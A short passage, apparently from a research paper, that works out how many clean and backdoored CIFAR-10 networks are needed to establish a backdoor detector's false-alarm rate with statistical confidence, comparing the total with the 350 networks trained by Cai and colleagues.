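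A test on only a few clean networks cannot establish that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. If a detector raises no false alarms on 25 clean networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean networks. Testing one attack on CIFAR-10 with ten target classes, four poisoning rates and five networks for each combination would take another 200 networks, these ones backdoored. The total would be 500, compared with the 350 that Cai and colleagues trained. The clean networks could be reused to test every other attack on the same dataset and network design.
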